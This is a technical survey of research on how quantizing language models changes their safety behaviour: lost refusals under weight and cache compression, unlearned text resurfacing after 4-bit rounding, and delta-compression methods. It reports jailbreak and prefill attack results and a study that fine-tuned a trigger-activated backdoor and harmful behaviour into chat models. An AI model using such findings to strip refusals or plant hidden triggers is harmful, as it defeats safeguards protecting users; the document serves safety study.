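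The share of refusals lost varied widely even at the same number of bits. Xu and colleagues ran Qwen 2.5 7B in vLLM, a program for serving models, with two 8-bit floating-point formats for the cache. The model lost 30.3% of its refusals with one format and 7.1% with the other, but only 0.2% with simulated rounding to 8-bit integers. Differences between models were just as large. Gemma 2 9B kept nearly all its refusals at 3 bits and lost 91.8% of them at 2. Xu and colleagues attribute such differences to which channels of the cache carry the features that produce refusals.

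Their basic cache quantizer rounds each vector as it arrives, without minimising an error on calibration text. A lack of harmful requests in the calibration set therefore cannot explain these losses.

### Audits that found little or no loss

Prasad and Pal (2026), in *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*, tested nine instruction-tuned models from six families at 16, 8 and 4 bits. A panel of six models judged about 322,000 answers. With AWQ at 4 bits, the attack success rate stayed the same or fell in seven of the nine models. The clearest exception was SmolLM3 3B, already the weakest of the nine, where the rate rose from 18.5% to 36.0%. AWQ also produced some of the largest losses in Kadadekar's audit, so the use of AWQ does not by itself predict the result.

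*Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability* (2025) is a broader comparison, covering 66 quantized variants of four models, with human safety labels for 4,268 answers. The variants were made with four post-training methods and two that train the model with rounding in place. Both kinds of quantization could reduce safety, and no method was best across all benchmarks, precisions and models. The two methods that involved training did worse, possibly in part because even fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals.

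Results from 2024 were also mixed, according to *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto, 2026). Kumar and colleagues found that moderate quantization could make models more resistant to jailbreaks, but excessive quantization made them more vulnerable. Belkhiter and colleagues reported that GPTQ and AWQ could protect models against attacks transferred from another model but make them more vulnerable to direct attacks. Hong and colleagues found that Llama 2 models kept or improved their fairness scores at 4 bits or more, and that quantization was generally safer than pruning.

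Al Hakim and colleagues conclude that quantization consistently degrades fairness and safety, but not all their fairness results support this. On StereoSet, a test of stereotypical associations, Qwen 2.5 7B's combined score improved by 0.6 to 1.9 points under all five quantization methods they tried.

Larger models have changed fairly little in open-ended tests of bias under moderate compression. In *QuantiBias*, Ferrara (2026) asked Qwen 3.6 27B and Gemma 4 31B to continue articles that opened with a stereotype, and counted answers that challenged, corrected or declined it. Down to 4.0 bits per weight, the share of such answers changed by −1.1 to +4.4 points. At 2.8 bits and below, it fell by 25 to 54 points.

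Refusal rates in the Qwen models barely changed during that collapse. At 2.8 bits, Qwen still refused at least 98% of directly harmful requests, but 26% of its article continuations only repeated the opening. Bonsai 27B, a 1-bit model trained from Qwen 3.6 27B, refused 98.8% of harmful requests but endorsed the stereotype in 28.1% of its continuations, compared with 7.7% for the original. Testing only refusals can therefore miss the loss of other behaviours, just as testing only quality can miss the loss of refusals.

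*Quantization Amplifies Determinism, Not Bias* (Kurtskhalia, 2026) reports no increase in stereotyped answers when Qwen 3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion weights were compressed to 4 bits. However, the smallest model's answers became less varied. When asked 20 times to name a trusted car brand for someone who can charge only at public stations, the original recommended Tesla 13 times and three other brands the remaining seven times, while the 4-bit version recommended Tesla every time. This was the largest shift for any prompt, and most prompts showed no such change.

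### Different errors of the same size

The audits might disagree because some models are fragile and would refuse less after any disturbance of a given size. In *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, Kaya (2026) tested this idea on three models with 3 to 4 billion weights.

In one test, Kaya supplied the first eight tokens of a compliant reply to a harmful request and let the model continue. Qwen 2.5 3B produced harmful content 18.0% of the time at full precision and 24.2% at 4 bits. In the other, the models received jailbreak prompts and wrote the whole reply themselves. Llama 3.2 3B complied with 45.0% of these prompts at full precision and 34.8% at 4 bits. Its refusal rate on harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak also rose by 5.7 points, so it had not become better at recognising harm. Qwen 3 4B showed no significant change in either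 test.

Kaya then replaced the rounding errors with other errors of the same size, either by shuffling the real ones within small groups of weights or by drawing random noise. Across six such versions of each model, compliance changed by an average of +0.4 points in Qwen and −1.1 in Llama, far less than with the real errors. Adding the real errors with their signs reversed moved the compliance estimates for both models in the opposite direction, though neither change was significant on its own. So the direction of each model's shift depended more on the pattern of the errors than on their size.

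This is direct evidence that errors of equal size can affect behaviour differently, at least when size is measured as the distance between the old and new weights. But some large individual shifts cancel out in the average. The six altered versions of Llama ranged from 7.3 points less compliant to 6.5 points more, so an arbitrary error can also change a model noticeably.

Likelihood on ordinary text did not reliably indicate changes in how the model responded to jailbreaks. When Kaya added only half of the real error to Llama's weights, compliance with jailbreaks fell by 5.8 points, while the average negative log-likelihood on harmless replies rose by just 0.005 nats per token.

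If the particular errors matter, two audits can disagree even about the same model. Llama 3.2 3B has moved in both directions at roughly 4 bits:

| Audit and test | Quantization | Shift towards compliance (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Kadadekar, harmful requests | AWQ | +22.7 |
| Kadadekar, harmful requests | GPTQ | +20.9 |
| Kaya, jailbreak prompts | AWQ | +1.0 |
| Kaya, jailbreak prompts | GPTQ | −5.2 |
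| Kaya, jailbreak prompts | Nearest rounding | −10.3 |
| Kaya, jailbreak prompts | Q4_K_M | +2.5 |

The first two figures are losses of refusals, and the others are changes in judged compliance. Kaya's AWQ and Q4_K_M shifts are small enough to be due to chance. The prompts, judges and software also differed, so the table cannot show how much of the disagreement comes from rounding. In both audits, Q4_K_M changed this model little.

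### Bits, model size and noise

Models with the same label, such as "3-bit", can differ in precision. Ferrara measured the files and found that two builds labelled 3-bit stored 4.0 and 4.3 bits per weight, because they kept some components at higher precision. Ferrara also cites an experiment in which 3-bit quantization turned 6 to 21% of previously unbiased answers on BBQ, a multiple-choice test of social bias, into stereotypical ones. Ferrara's own "3-bit" models were stable, but they may have been less compressed, so the two results need not conflict.

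Q4_K_M has a similar advantage because it stores about 5.0 bits per weight, compared with 4.5 for the AWQ and GPTQ models in Kaya's tests. But the extra half bit is not the whole explanation, because another format with 5.0 bits made Qwen 2.5 3B 4.1 points more likely to continue a harmful reply, while Q4_K_M did not.

Small models seem more likely to lose refusals when compressed. The worst losses in Kadadekar's audit were in Llama 3.2 1B and Phi-2, and Al Hakim and colleagues note that larger models behaved more consistently in the comparison of 66 variants. But a large model can still lose most of its refusals at very low precision. Qwen 2.5 72B lost 98.4% of its refusals with a 2-bit cache.

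Some apparent changes are noise. Rounding to 8 bits left the overall rates in Kaya's first test almost unchanged, but it changed the judged label on 3 to 10% of prompts, with the changes in each direction roughly cancelling out. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports that even in uncompressed Llama 3.1 8B, the flip rate for refusal decisions rose from 5.1% at temperature 0 to 23.6% at temperature 1 (higher temperatures make sampling more random).

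### What counts as a lost refusal?

Multiple-choice tests and free writing can give different results for the same model. Agnihotri, Xu and Vath (2026), in *Jagged Robustness*, tested Qwen 3 4B both ways. At 4 bits, its multiple-choice scores for bias, truthfulness and ethics changed by −3.0, +0.4 and −5.4 points, about the same range as the changes in its general-knowledge scores. In free writing, it complied with 53.7% of requests to deceive, up from 42.7%.

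The results for ordinary harmful requests were less clear. On SORRY-Bench, the model fulfilled 14.7% of requests at full precision, 19.0% with plain 4-bit rounding and 11.0% with AWQ. Out of 300 prompts, that is 13 more harmful answers with plain rounding and 11 fewer with AWQ, so either difference could be due to chance. Quality also fell under plain 4-bit rounding, with success on everyday user requests down 8.3 points.

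Incoherent answers can also be counted as compliance. Plain 4-bit rounding raised Qwen 3 1.7B's fulfilment rate on SORRY-Bench from 56.7% to 77.6%, but the share of repetitive, incoherent answers rose from 3.1% to 42%. When a user asked for the meanest possible insult, the model didn't refuse, but it repeated itself about "insinuating" instead of supplying one. The model's score on a coding test fell from 41.5% to 9.2%, so a quality check would have exposed the problem. Ferrara saw a related error in tests of bias, where one judge labelled dozens of answers as endorsing a stereotype when they only repeated the prompt.

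Automated judges can also miss harm. Kaya labelled 400 pairs of replies by hand and estimated that 4-bit rounding made Qwen 2.5 3B 19.4 percentage points more likely to continue a harmful reply. The automated judge's estimate was 6.2 points, about a third of that. Kaya and the judge disagreed mostly about replies that hit the 128-token limit just as the model was starting to comply. Kaya was the only human labeller and the interval was wide, from 6.0 to 33.4 points, so the direction of the change is more certain than its size.

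### Is the objective responsible?

Quality scores are poor substitutes for safety tests, but that does not show that a reconstruction objective caused the lost refusals. In Kadadekar's audit, refusals fell further in the AWQ and GPTQ models than in the GGUF ones. The two groups differ in several ways, including bits per weight, rounding method and use of calibration text, and any of these could explain the larger drop.

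A model can also lose refusals without a sophisticated compression objective. Plain rounding caused the loss in the cache experiments, and it also produced Qwen 2.5 3B's shift in Kaya's tests. AWQ, which uses calibration text, stores weights in the same 4.5-bit format as plain rounding. It reduced Qwen's shift only from 6.2 to 4.8 points, but it eliminated Llama 3.2 3B's 10.3-point drop in compliance. Changing which errors a method makes can therefore change refusals without adding bits, though the effect depends on the model.

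Even that comparison does not isolate the objective, because AWQ also rescales the weights before rounding them.

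## Can rounding erase what fine-tuning added?

Yu and colleagues at Tencent isolated the effect of the compression objective in the March 2026 paper that introduces Delta-Aware Quantization (DAQ). They kept the model and number format fixed and changed only the rule for choosing which rounding errors to accept.

If a weight is 5.0 in the pre-trained model and fine-tuning raises it to 5.3, rounding to the nearest value on a grid of whole numbers returns it to 5.0, erasing the change. Rounding up to 6.0 would preserve the direction of the change, but the squared error would be 0.49 instead of 0.09, so minimising the error restores the pre-trained weight.

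### The pre-trained weights cancel out

One might hope to fix this by measuring the error on the weight delta instead of on the weights. That makes no difference, because the pre-trained weights cancel:

‖(Q(W_ft) − W_base) − (W_ft − W_base)‖² = ‖Q(W_ft) − W_ft‖²

Here W_ft and W_base are the fine-tuned and pre-trained weights. The left side is the squared error on the delta, and the right side is the ordinary squared error on the weights. The loss does not depend on the pre-trained weights, so an error that reverses the fine-tuning gives the same loss as an equally large error that doesn't.

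Yu and colleagues go further and describe the objective as biased towards the pre-trained model, but the identity doesn't show this. The loss ignores the pre-trained weights, so there is no general reason for it to favour them. In the example, minimising it restored 5.0 because 5.0 was on the grid. If fine-tuning had moved a weight from 5.3 to 5.6, rounding both values to the nearest grid point would have given 5 and 6, increasing the difference from 0.3 to 1.

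### Why small changes usually survive

If many weights all rise by 0.3 and their starting values are spread evenly between whole numbers, 30% of them cross a halfway point and their rounded values rise by 1. The other 70% round to the same value as before, so the average change after rounding is still 0.3.

Yuan and Yuan (2026), in *BFloat16 Writeback Freezing Makes LLM Unlearning Fragile to Wide-Gap Four-Bit Quantization*, give the general result. For a grid with step s and an update d smaller than s, the change in the rounded weight has

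mean = d and variance = s|d| − d².

When an update to a single weight is 0.01 steps, the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.1 steps, roughly ten times the update. Averaging over 10,000 such weights leaves the update at 0.01 steps but reduces the noise to about 0.001 steps.

This calculation assumes that the starting points are evenly spread and unrelated to the updates, which Yuan and Yuan call a heuristic. Rounding also adds errors that can damage a behaviour even when the update survives on average. But even when each change is smaller than a grid step, rounding erases fine-tuning only if something lines the weights up with the grid or confines the updates to places where rounding removes them.

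### Delta-Aware Quantization

DAQ replaces squared error with a score that depends on the pre-trained weights. It compares the weight delta ΔW with the delta after quantization, ΔW_q = Q(W_ft) − W_base. The first score is the sign preservation rate, the share of weights whose change keeps its direction:

SignRate = (1/N) Σ 1[sign(ΔWᵢ) = sign(ΔW_q,ᵢ)]

The bracket counts 1 when the signs match and 0 otherwise. The sign of zero is zero, so a changed weight that rounds exactly back to its pre-trained value counts as lost. The second score, cosine similarity, also takes the sizes of the changes into account:

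CosSim = (ΔW · ΔW_q) / (‖ΔW‖ ‖ΔW_q‖)

It is 1 when the two deltas point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when quantization has reversed the fine-tuning.

DAQ still rounds every weight to the nearest grid point, but it changes the scale and therefore the grid. In the example, a step of 1.15 puts grid points at 4.6 and 5.75, so 5.3 rounds to 5.75. The squared error rises from 0.09 to 0.20, but the weight stays above 5.0. This grid therefore scores better than the original on the sign objective, but worse on MSE.

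The search starts from a default scale, which maps the largest weight to the largest number the format can hold. It tries five multiples of that scale across a range such as 0.8 to 1.25, then ten more around the best of the five. It needs only the two sets of weights and no calibration text. (Wee and colleagues' contrastive loss also uses the pre-trained model, but it compares outputs.)

### Lower error, worse behaviour

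Yu and colleagues fine-tuned DeepSeek-V3 on a toy dataset of dialogues in a distinctive style and stored the result in FP8, an 8-bit floating-point format, with one scale per block or per channel. The answers were scored from 0 to 2 on a rubric, separately for style and general quality. BF16 in the table is the 16-bit format of the uncompressed models.

| Model or scale rule | Distance from fine-tuned weights | Style | General |
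|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained, BF16 | – | 0.215 | 1.501 |
| Fine-tuned, BF16 | 0 | 1.709 | 1.438 |
| Block, default scale | 48,641 | 1.081 | 1.491 |
| Block, MSE search | 28,634 | 0.260 | 1.571 |
| Block, cosine search | 57,445 | 1.647 | 1.463 |
| Block, sign search | 66,939 | 1.718 | 1.380 |
| Channel, default scale | 51,790 | 1.323 | 1.501 |
| Channel, MSE search | 33,460 | 0.440 | 1.493 |
| Channel, cosine search | 63,039 | 1.726 | 1.471 |
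| Channel, sign search | 66,691 | 1.761 | 1.438 |

Each search covered three ranges of scales. The table lists the lowest style score for MSE and the highest for the two delta-aware objectives, but even MSE's highest score (0.642) was below the delta-aware objectives' lowest (1.505).

With the same format throughout, the method with lower weight error preserved the style less well. Choosing block scales by MSE cut the distance from the fine-tuned weights by 41%, but the style score fell almost to that of the pre-trained model. The sign search kept the style, although it increased the distance by 38% compared with the default scale. A test of general quality would have ranked the MSE-scaled model higher, even though it had lost the style.

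This is the clearest demonstration so far that a reconstruction loss can rank candidates in the wrong order. It is weaker evidence that the two proposed scores, sign rate and cosine, measure behaviour. The default block scale had a sign rate of 54.5%, a cosine of 0.239 and a style score of 1.081. One of the channel scales chosen by MSE had a higher sign rate (58.4%) and almost the same cosine (0.236), but its style score was only 0.569. Among the block scales chosen by sign, the one with the highest sign rate (82.3%) had the lowest style score.

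### Was the pre-trained model already on the grid?

DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3's weights in FP8. According to a footnote in the DAQ paper, Yu and colleagues converted them to BF16 before using them as the pre-trained model. The pre-trained weights may therefore have been on or very near an FP8 grid before fine-tuning began, just as 5 is still a whole number when written as 5.0. Yu and colleagues don't discuss this possibility, so what follows is an inference from their footnote.

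The FP8 format they used keeps four significant bits, so neighbouring values near a weight w are between |w|/16 and |w|/8 apart. If a weight starts exactly on a grid point and the scale doesn't change, any update smaller than |w|/32 rounds back to the start. None of these updates is large enough to round to the next grid point, so no updates are rounded up to offset the ones that are lost. *Steepest Paths First* (Lin, Fang and Yan, 2026) describes the same effect for weights that start on the BF16 grid.

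An MSE search would then favour the old grid, because with the scale aligned, the only remaining error is the fine-tuning change, which may be much smaller than normal rounding error. Changing a floating-point scale by a few per cent usually has little effect on the error, because the format has similar relative precision at every size. Here, however, searching within about 11% of the default scale reduced the distance by 41% for blocks and 35% for channels. That search sampled scales more finely than the others, and it produced the smallest error and the worst style for both blocks and channels.

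The channel results fit this explanation less well. Each block of the released weights has its own scale, so a single scale for a whole channel could align with only some of the block scales. But partial alignment might explain why the default channel scale kept more of the style than the default block scale, despite its larger error.

If the inference is right, MSE does fail in this experiment, but under conditions that make failure unusually likely. The sign objective may also have helped mainly by moving the grid off the pre-trained weights. If so, a random scale might have done nearly as well. Repeating the test on a model that has never been in FP8, with a random scale as a control, would check both points.

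The authors caution that they tested one model, one number format and few metrics, and they expect the two scores to be less informative when fine-tuning has changed the weights a lot. The training data taught a conversational style, and no test measured refusals.

### Forgotten text that comes back

Research on unlearning, which is fine-tuning that makes a model forget chosen material, such as private or copyrighted text, while keeping the rest of its knowledge, provides a second test. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found that rounding to 4 bits can undo unlearning. With methods that also tried to protect other knowledge, models retained on average 21% of the targeted knowledge at full precision and 83% at 4 bits. Rounding to 8 bits had little effect.

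Their results for one method on a set of BBC news articles show how complete the reversal can be. Higher scores mean that the model remembers more:

| Model | Recites forgotten articles | Answers about forgotten articles | Answers about other articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, full precision | 58.4 | 63.9 | 55.2 |
| Unlearned, full precision | 16.6 | 36.6 | 33.3 |
| Unlearned, 4 bits | 34.1 | 53.7 | 48.8 |
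| Original, 4 bits | 34.2 | 54.4 | 48.2 |

At 4 bits, the unlearned model is almost indistinguishable from the original. Rounding also removes the collateral damage from unlearning, so the model answers questions about the other articles better than it did before rounding. Random damage would not produce this improvement. GPTQ and AWQ, calibrated on general text, gave nearly the same results as plain rounding, with recitation scores of 32.8 and 31.6.

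Zhang and colleagues explain that most weights stay in the same rounding interval because unlearning uses very low learning rates, and *QUAIL* (2026) makes the same argument. But this is normal for a small update, and the few weights that cross a boundary should make up for those that don't. Something else must have prevented that here.

### Updates that training never recorded

Yuan and Yuan trace the problem to how the unlearning software stored weights during training. It used BF16, in which the gap between neighbouring numbers grows with their size. *Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates* (2026) gives |w|/512 as the threshold below which nearest rounding discards an update. For a weight of 0.01, that is about 0.00002, but the learning rate in these experiments allowed steps of only about 0.00001. Each step rounds back to 0.01 before the next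 begins, so a hundred steps in the same direction leave the weight unchanged.

In Zhang and colleagues' software, this left about 83% of the weights unchanged. Almost all the weights that changed were smaller than about 0.004, where BF16 numbers are close together. 4-bit rounding is most likely to remove updates to weights this small, because its coarse grid rounds many such weights to zero or the values next to zero, both before and after training.

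Yuan and Yuan tested this by changing only how training rounded its updates. Stochastic rounding rounds a weight up or down at random, with probabilities that make the result correct on average, so small steps accumulate. With nearest rounding, 17% of the weights in Llama 2 7B changed, and recitation of the forgotten news articles rose from 0 to 30.2 when they compressed the model to FP4, a 4-bit floating-point format. With stochastic rounding, 92% of the weights changed, and recitation reached only 0.09 after compression.

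At that point both models had forgotten more than intended, which might have hidden a rebound, so Yuan and Yuan also stopped training early, when the models still recited some of the text. FP4 then raised the score by 24.9 points with nearest rounding and by 2.1 points with stochastic rounding.

To separate the effect of the updates' location from that of BF16, Yuan and Yuan trained a 1-billion-weight model in 32-bit arithmetic but let only 9% of the weights change. Rounding to FP4 raised the probability of the forgotten answers by 26 points when these were the weights nearest zero, but lowered it slightly when they were random weights or the largest ones. Location isn't the only factor, because in other runs larger updates survived better even when nearly all of them were still to weights near zero.

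The result also depends on how many weights share a scale. GPTQ with one scale per channel restored much of the recitation, but with the common group size of 128, recitation rose by only about 2 points in the one training run tested. Larger groups tend to have coarser grids, which round more small weights to zero. Group size may explain why Zhang and colleagues' GPTQ and AWQ results were worse, but they did not report the sizes they used.

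### A refusal that survives or disappears

Yuan and Yuan also tested refusal, a behaviour much closer to the subject of this debate. They trained Qwen 2.5 1.5B to answer harmful requests with a standard refusal, using 400 harmful requests and 400 ordinary ones. The table shows the percentage of 100 other harmful requests that the model refused, averaged over three training runs. NF4 and MXFP4 are two more 4-bit formats, and pruning removed the smallest 20% of the weights.

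| Weight storage during training | Uncompressed | FP4 | NF4 | MXFP4 | Pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16, nearest rounding | 99.0 | 48.3 | 96.7 | 85.7 | 12.3 |
| BF16, stochastic rounding | 99.3 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.0 | 99.3 |
| 32-bit copy | 99.0 | 98.3 | 99.3 | 99.0 | 99.0 |

The three kinds of model were equally likely to refuse before compression. Yuan and Yuan measured how much of each weight update remained in its original direction after compression, on a scale where 1 means full preservation. With nearest rounding, the score was 0.24 for FP4 and 0.00 for pruning, compared with about 1 for the other two storage methods. Rounding can therefore erase a refusal that fine-tuning added, but whether it does can depend on the arithmetic used in training, before anyone chooses a compression objective.

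However, the refusal behaviour was cruder than what normal safety training produces. Before compression, the models also refused 93 to 98% of safe requests that merely sounded dangerous. The test counted refusals by matching phrases. Standard mixed-precision training avoids the freezing problem by keeping a 32-bit copy of the weights, so a chat model trained that way should be much less vulnerable to this kind of erasure.

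### Making unlearning survive

To remedy this, Zhang and colleagues raised the learning rate and updated only the parts of the model most involved in the forgotten material. With one unlearning method on the Harry Potter novels, this lowered the 4-bit model's recitation score from 66.0 to 0.0. With another method, the model's score on a test of truthfulness fell from 35.1 to 0.2, even at full precision. Yuan and Yuan found in a single run that the higher learning rate worked at least as well without restricting the updates, which suggests that most of the benefit came from escaping the freeze.

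Abitante, Pasquali and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation*, put the change into two small matrices and added their scaled product to the original weights only after training. This let them use learning rates of 0.0001 or more. On the same novels, the 4-bit model's score for retained knowledge rose from 50.2 to 58.1 with one unlearning method, which they attribute to the larger updates. Separate matrices could also help by accumulating small steps that BF16 would round away if training added them directly to large weights.

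*Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) concentrates the updates in a few layers. It measures success by the bin-change fraction, the share of edited weights that round to a different value after unlearning. This fraction can be low even when the average update survives in full. For example, if every update is a hundredth of a rounding step, only about 1% of the weights will change bins.

Training against rounding directly has worked less well. In *DurableUn*, Khan and Sohel (2026) simulated 4-bit rounding of small adapter matrices. With a basic unlearning method, rounding raised accuracy on the forgotten material from 0.028 to 0.262. When they added the rounding to the training objective, accuracy on the forgotten material after rounding fell to 0.044, but accuracy on material the model should have kept also fell, from 0.521 to 0.045.

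Khan and Sohel's simulation may also be unreliable, because one model that had not forgotten the material scored 0.636 at full precision and 0.613 at 4 bits, but 0.000 at 8 bits. Finer rounding should not erase knowledge that coarser rounding keeps, so the simulated 8-bit models were probably broken. When Khan and Sohel merged the adapters into the model and used real NF4 quantization, they found no recovery of forgotten material.

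### Storing the change separately

Another option is to leave the pre-trained weights alone and compress only the delta. In 2024, Liu and colleagues' BitDelta reduced each weight's change to one bit, its sign. All the changes in a matrix share one size, γ:

W ≈ W_base + γ · sign(ΔW)

The method sets γ to the average size of the changes, then adjusts it to keep the compressed model's outputs on calibration text close to those of the fine-tuned model. For four changes of 0.0040, 0.0004, −0.0002 and −0.0002, γ would start at 0.0012. The largest change would shrink to less than a third of its size, and the two smallest would grow sixfold.

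BitDelta is meant for serving many fine-tuned versions of one model. At 16 bits per weight, ten separate models need ten times the storage of one, while a shared base with ten 1-bit deltas needs only about 1.6 times as much as one model. BitDelta saves nothing for a single fine-tuned model, because the full-precision base still has to be in memory, so it cannot replace 4-bit quantization in that case.

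Later methods aim for a more accurate delta. *Delta-CoMe* (2024) mixes several precisions, and Li and colleagues combine quantization with a low-rank correction. *Seeing Delta Parameters as JPEG Images* (2025) applies the transform used in JPEG compression. Its compressed models outperformed the fine-tuned originals on two safety-related benchmarks, SafetyBench and BBQ, but neither benchmark measures how often a model refuses a harmful request.

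In *Quantized Delta Weight Is Safety Keeper*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned unwanted behaviours into chat models and tested whether 1-bit deltas kept them. In one experiment, they trained the model to begin its answer with "This answer has been watermarked." when the prompt contained a trigger phrase. Llama 2 7B did so 95% of the time after fine-tuning. Quantizing the full weights with GPTQ or to 8-bit integers left the rate at 94%, but a 1-bit delta cut it to 9%. In Mistral 7B, the 1-bit delta reduced the rate from 83% to 34%.

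After fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, Llama 2 7B gave harmful answers to 24% of test requests. The rate was the same after full-weight quantization, but it was only 2% with a 1-bit delta, which stores each weight's change from fine-tuning in one bit. The 1-bit delta preserved more of the improvement from fine-tuning on ordinary instructions. That fine-tuning raised the same model's accuracy on trivia questions from 48.2% to 63.9%, and the 1-bit version scored 57.6%.

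Liu, Sun and colleagues present this as a security benefit, because the compression removed what an attacker had added. The same loss would be harmful if the added behaviour were a refusal, although they did not test that case. Their results also suggest that preserving the signs of the changes is not enough. A 1-bit delta keeps every sign, so it would score perfectly on DAQ's sign objective, but the watermark still disappeared from most answers.

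## Does matching the full output distribution preserve behaviour after all?

The sign objective and the 1-bit delta both concern a model's weights, but refusals are part of its output. If a compressed model produced every response with the same probability as the original, it would refuse exactly as often, however much its weights had changed. This is the best argument against the claim that reconstruction losses do not capture behaviour. KL divergence at the final output compares the models' response distributions directly, so a small enough divergence must leave the refusal rate almost unchanged.

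### A limit on lost refusals

For a given harmful prompt, let P be the original model's distribution over complete responses and Q the compressed model's. The total variation between them, TV, is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability over all responses. It is also the largest possible difference between the two models in the probability of any event. Refusal is an event, because each response either counts as a refusal or doesn't, so the models' refusal probabilities differ by at most TV. In *Accuracy is Not Enough*, Qamar, Sparrenberg and colleagues (2026) prove the more general rule that merging outcomes into broader categories never increases total variation.

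Pinsker's inequality connects total variation to KL divergence. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) gives it as TV² ≤ KL/2, so

|P(refuse) − Q(refuse)| ≤ TV(P, Q) ≤ √(KL(P ‖ Q) / 2).

The KL divergence in this formula covers whole responses. By the chain rule, it equals the sum of the average divergences at each token position, with the earlier tokens taken from the original model's responses. Measuring divergence on those responses is therefore enough here. If the compressed model opens with "Sure" instead, the sum already reflects the lower probability that model gives the original's opening, and the limit holds whatever it writes next.

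For a response of 200 tokens, the limits are:

| KL per token (nats) | KL per response (nats) | Largest change in the probability of refusing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| 0.001 | 0.2 | 0.32 |
| 0.004 | 0.8 | 0.63 |
| 0.01 | 2 | 1.00 |

At a KL divergence of 0.0001 nats per token, a model that refuses 95% of the time must still refuse at least 85% of the time. At 0.004, the refusal rate could drop to 32%, and from 0.01 upwards the inequality allows any change. The same limits apply to the refusal rate over a set of harmful prompts if the KL divergence is averaged over that set.

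When the original almost never complies, a different inequality gives a tighter limit than Pinsker's. *Phase Transitions in Bandits with Switching Constraints* (2019), which studies a different problem, gives KL ≥ (q − p)²/(2q) for an event whose probability rises from p to q. If the original complies 1% of the time and the divergence per response is 0.02 nats, the compressed model can comply at most 5.8% of the time, compared with 11% under Pinsker's inequality. At 0.8 nats per response, this inequality gives no limit either.

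4-bit models are mostly in the range where the guarantee fails. Tseng and colleagues measured a divergence of 0.013 to 0.019 nats per token for Llama 3.1 8B on WikiText-2, depending on the rounding method. Refusals are more predictable than Wikipedia articles, so the divergence on them may be much lower, but that needs measuring.

The limit is also tighter if the opening tokens determine whether a response is a refusal, because only those tokens count. With ten tokens at 0.004 nats each, the change is at most 0.14. Xu and colleagues provide some support for focusing on the opening. With a 4-bit cache, Qwen 2.5 7B lost 465 refusals on AdvBench, and every one of those replies differed from the original at the first token. Mistral 7B lost 50, and its replies first differed at about the eighth token on average and never later than the 31st. However, the divergence at these early tokens could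 be far above the average for the whole response.

The bound from Pinsker's inequality also applies only when the model samples its response at random. Many audits, including Kaya's, instead take the most likely token at every step. Suppose the original model gives a refusing first token a probability of 50.1% and a complying one 49.9%, and compression swaps the two. The KL divergence is only 0.000008 nats, but the model goes from always opening with the refusal to never doing so. A small KL divergence therefore doesn't protect a refusal with so narrow a margin under this kind of decoding.

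### A small average over all prompts

The guarantee depends on the divergence on the harmful prompts themselves. If one prompt in a thousand is harmful and the divergence averages 0.02 nats per response over all prompts, the harmful prompts could average 20 nats while the others have none. If only the overall average is known, it must be below 0.00002 nats per response, or about 0.0000001 per token, to guarantee that the refusal rate on harmful prompts changes by no more than 10 percentage points.

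Kaya's experiments show that a measurement on harmless prompts may reveal little. Kaya recorded the original model's most likely replies to 200 harmless prompts and calculated how much lower their log-likelihood was under each compressed model. Averaged over replies sampled randomly from the original model, this drop would equal the KL divergence, so Kaya's figures are an approximation.

In Qwen 2.5 3B, the MXFP4 version lost 0.265 nats of log-likelihood per token, more than any other working version, but was no more likely than the original to continue a harmful reply. The default 4-bit version lost 0.144 nats and was 6.2 points more likely than the original to continue one. In Llama 3.2 3B, as one would expect from KL divergence, MXFP4 lost more log-likelihood than the default (0.069 nats against 0.038) and changed compliance with jailbreaks more (by 16.0 points against 10.3). Ranking the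 two versions by divergence on harmless prompts would have matched the order of their behaviour changes in Llama, but not in Qwen.

### From KL divergence to layer-output error

KL divergence and the layer-wise loss are related. Gadhikar and colleagues derive one from the other, but each step of the derivation discards something that might matter for behaviour.

Let δ be the list of all the weight errors in the model. The KL divergence is zero when δ is zero and can never be negative, so it starts out flat. For small errors the leading term is quadratic:

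KL ≈ ½ δᵀ F δ, with F = E[∇log p(y | z) ∇log p(y | z)ᵀ].

Here z is a text, y is an output drawn from the model's own predictions, and the gradient ∇ measures how the log-probability of y changes with each weight. The Fisher information matrix F penalizes errors according to how strongly they affect the model's predictions, with almost no penalty for errors that leave the predictions unchanged.

The approximation is close for a small change to a model with one weight and two possible tokens. The weight is the log-odds of the first token, which has a probability of 90%, so F is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. Lowering the weight by 0.2 should give a KL divergence of about ½ × 0.09 × 0.2² = 0.0018 nats, compared with an exact value of 0.0019.

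F is far too large to store, so Gadhikar and colleagues first ignore interactions between layers. Within a layer, they call the inputs x and the gradients of the log-probability with respect to the layer's outputs g. They then assume that the gradients are independent of the inputs and that the tokens are independent of one another. Under these assumptions, F splits into two much smaller matrices. If D is the matrix of rounding errors in the layer, its share of the divergence is, apart from a constant that depends on the length of the text,

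½ tr(Dᵀ G D H), with G = E[g gᵀ] and H = E[x xᵀ].

H is the input matrix that GPTQ uses. G describes how much the final predictions depend on each of the layer's outputs and on pairs of them. Replacing G with the identity matrix leaves ½ tr(D H Dᵀ), which is half the layer-output error. GPTQ therefore minimises an approximation to KL divergence in which every output of a layer matters equally and independently. *FastKron* (Birnick and Saab, 2026) traces this independence to the same identity matrix.

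If the rest of the model uses only the sum of two outputs, errors of +0.1 and −0.1 cancel, while errors of +0.1 and +0.1 add up to 0.2. The squared layer-output error is 0.02 in both cases. If every entry of G is 1, the G-weighted error is the square of the summed errors, which is 0 in the first case and 0.04 in the second. If later layers used the sum to detect harmful requests, only the second pair of errors could impair detection, but GPTQ's objective would penalise both pairs equally.

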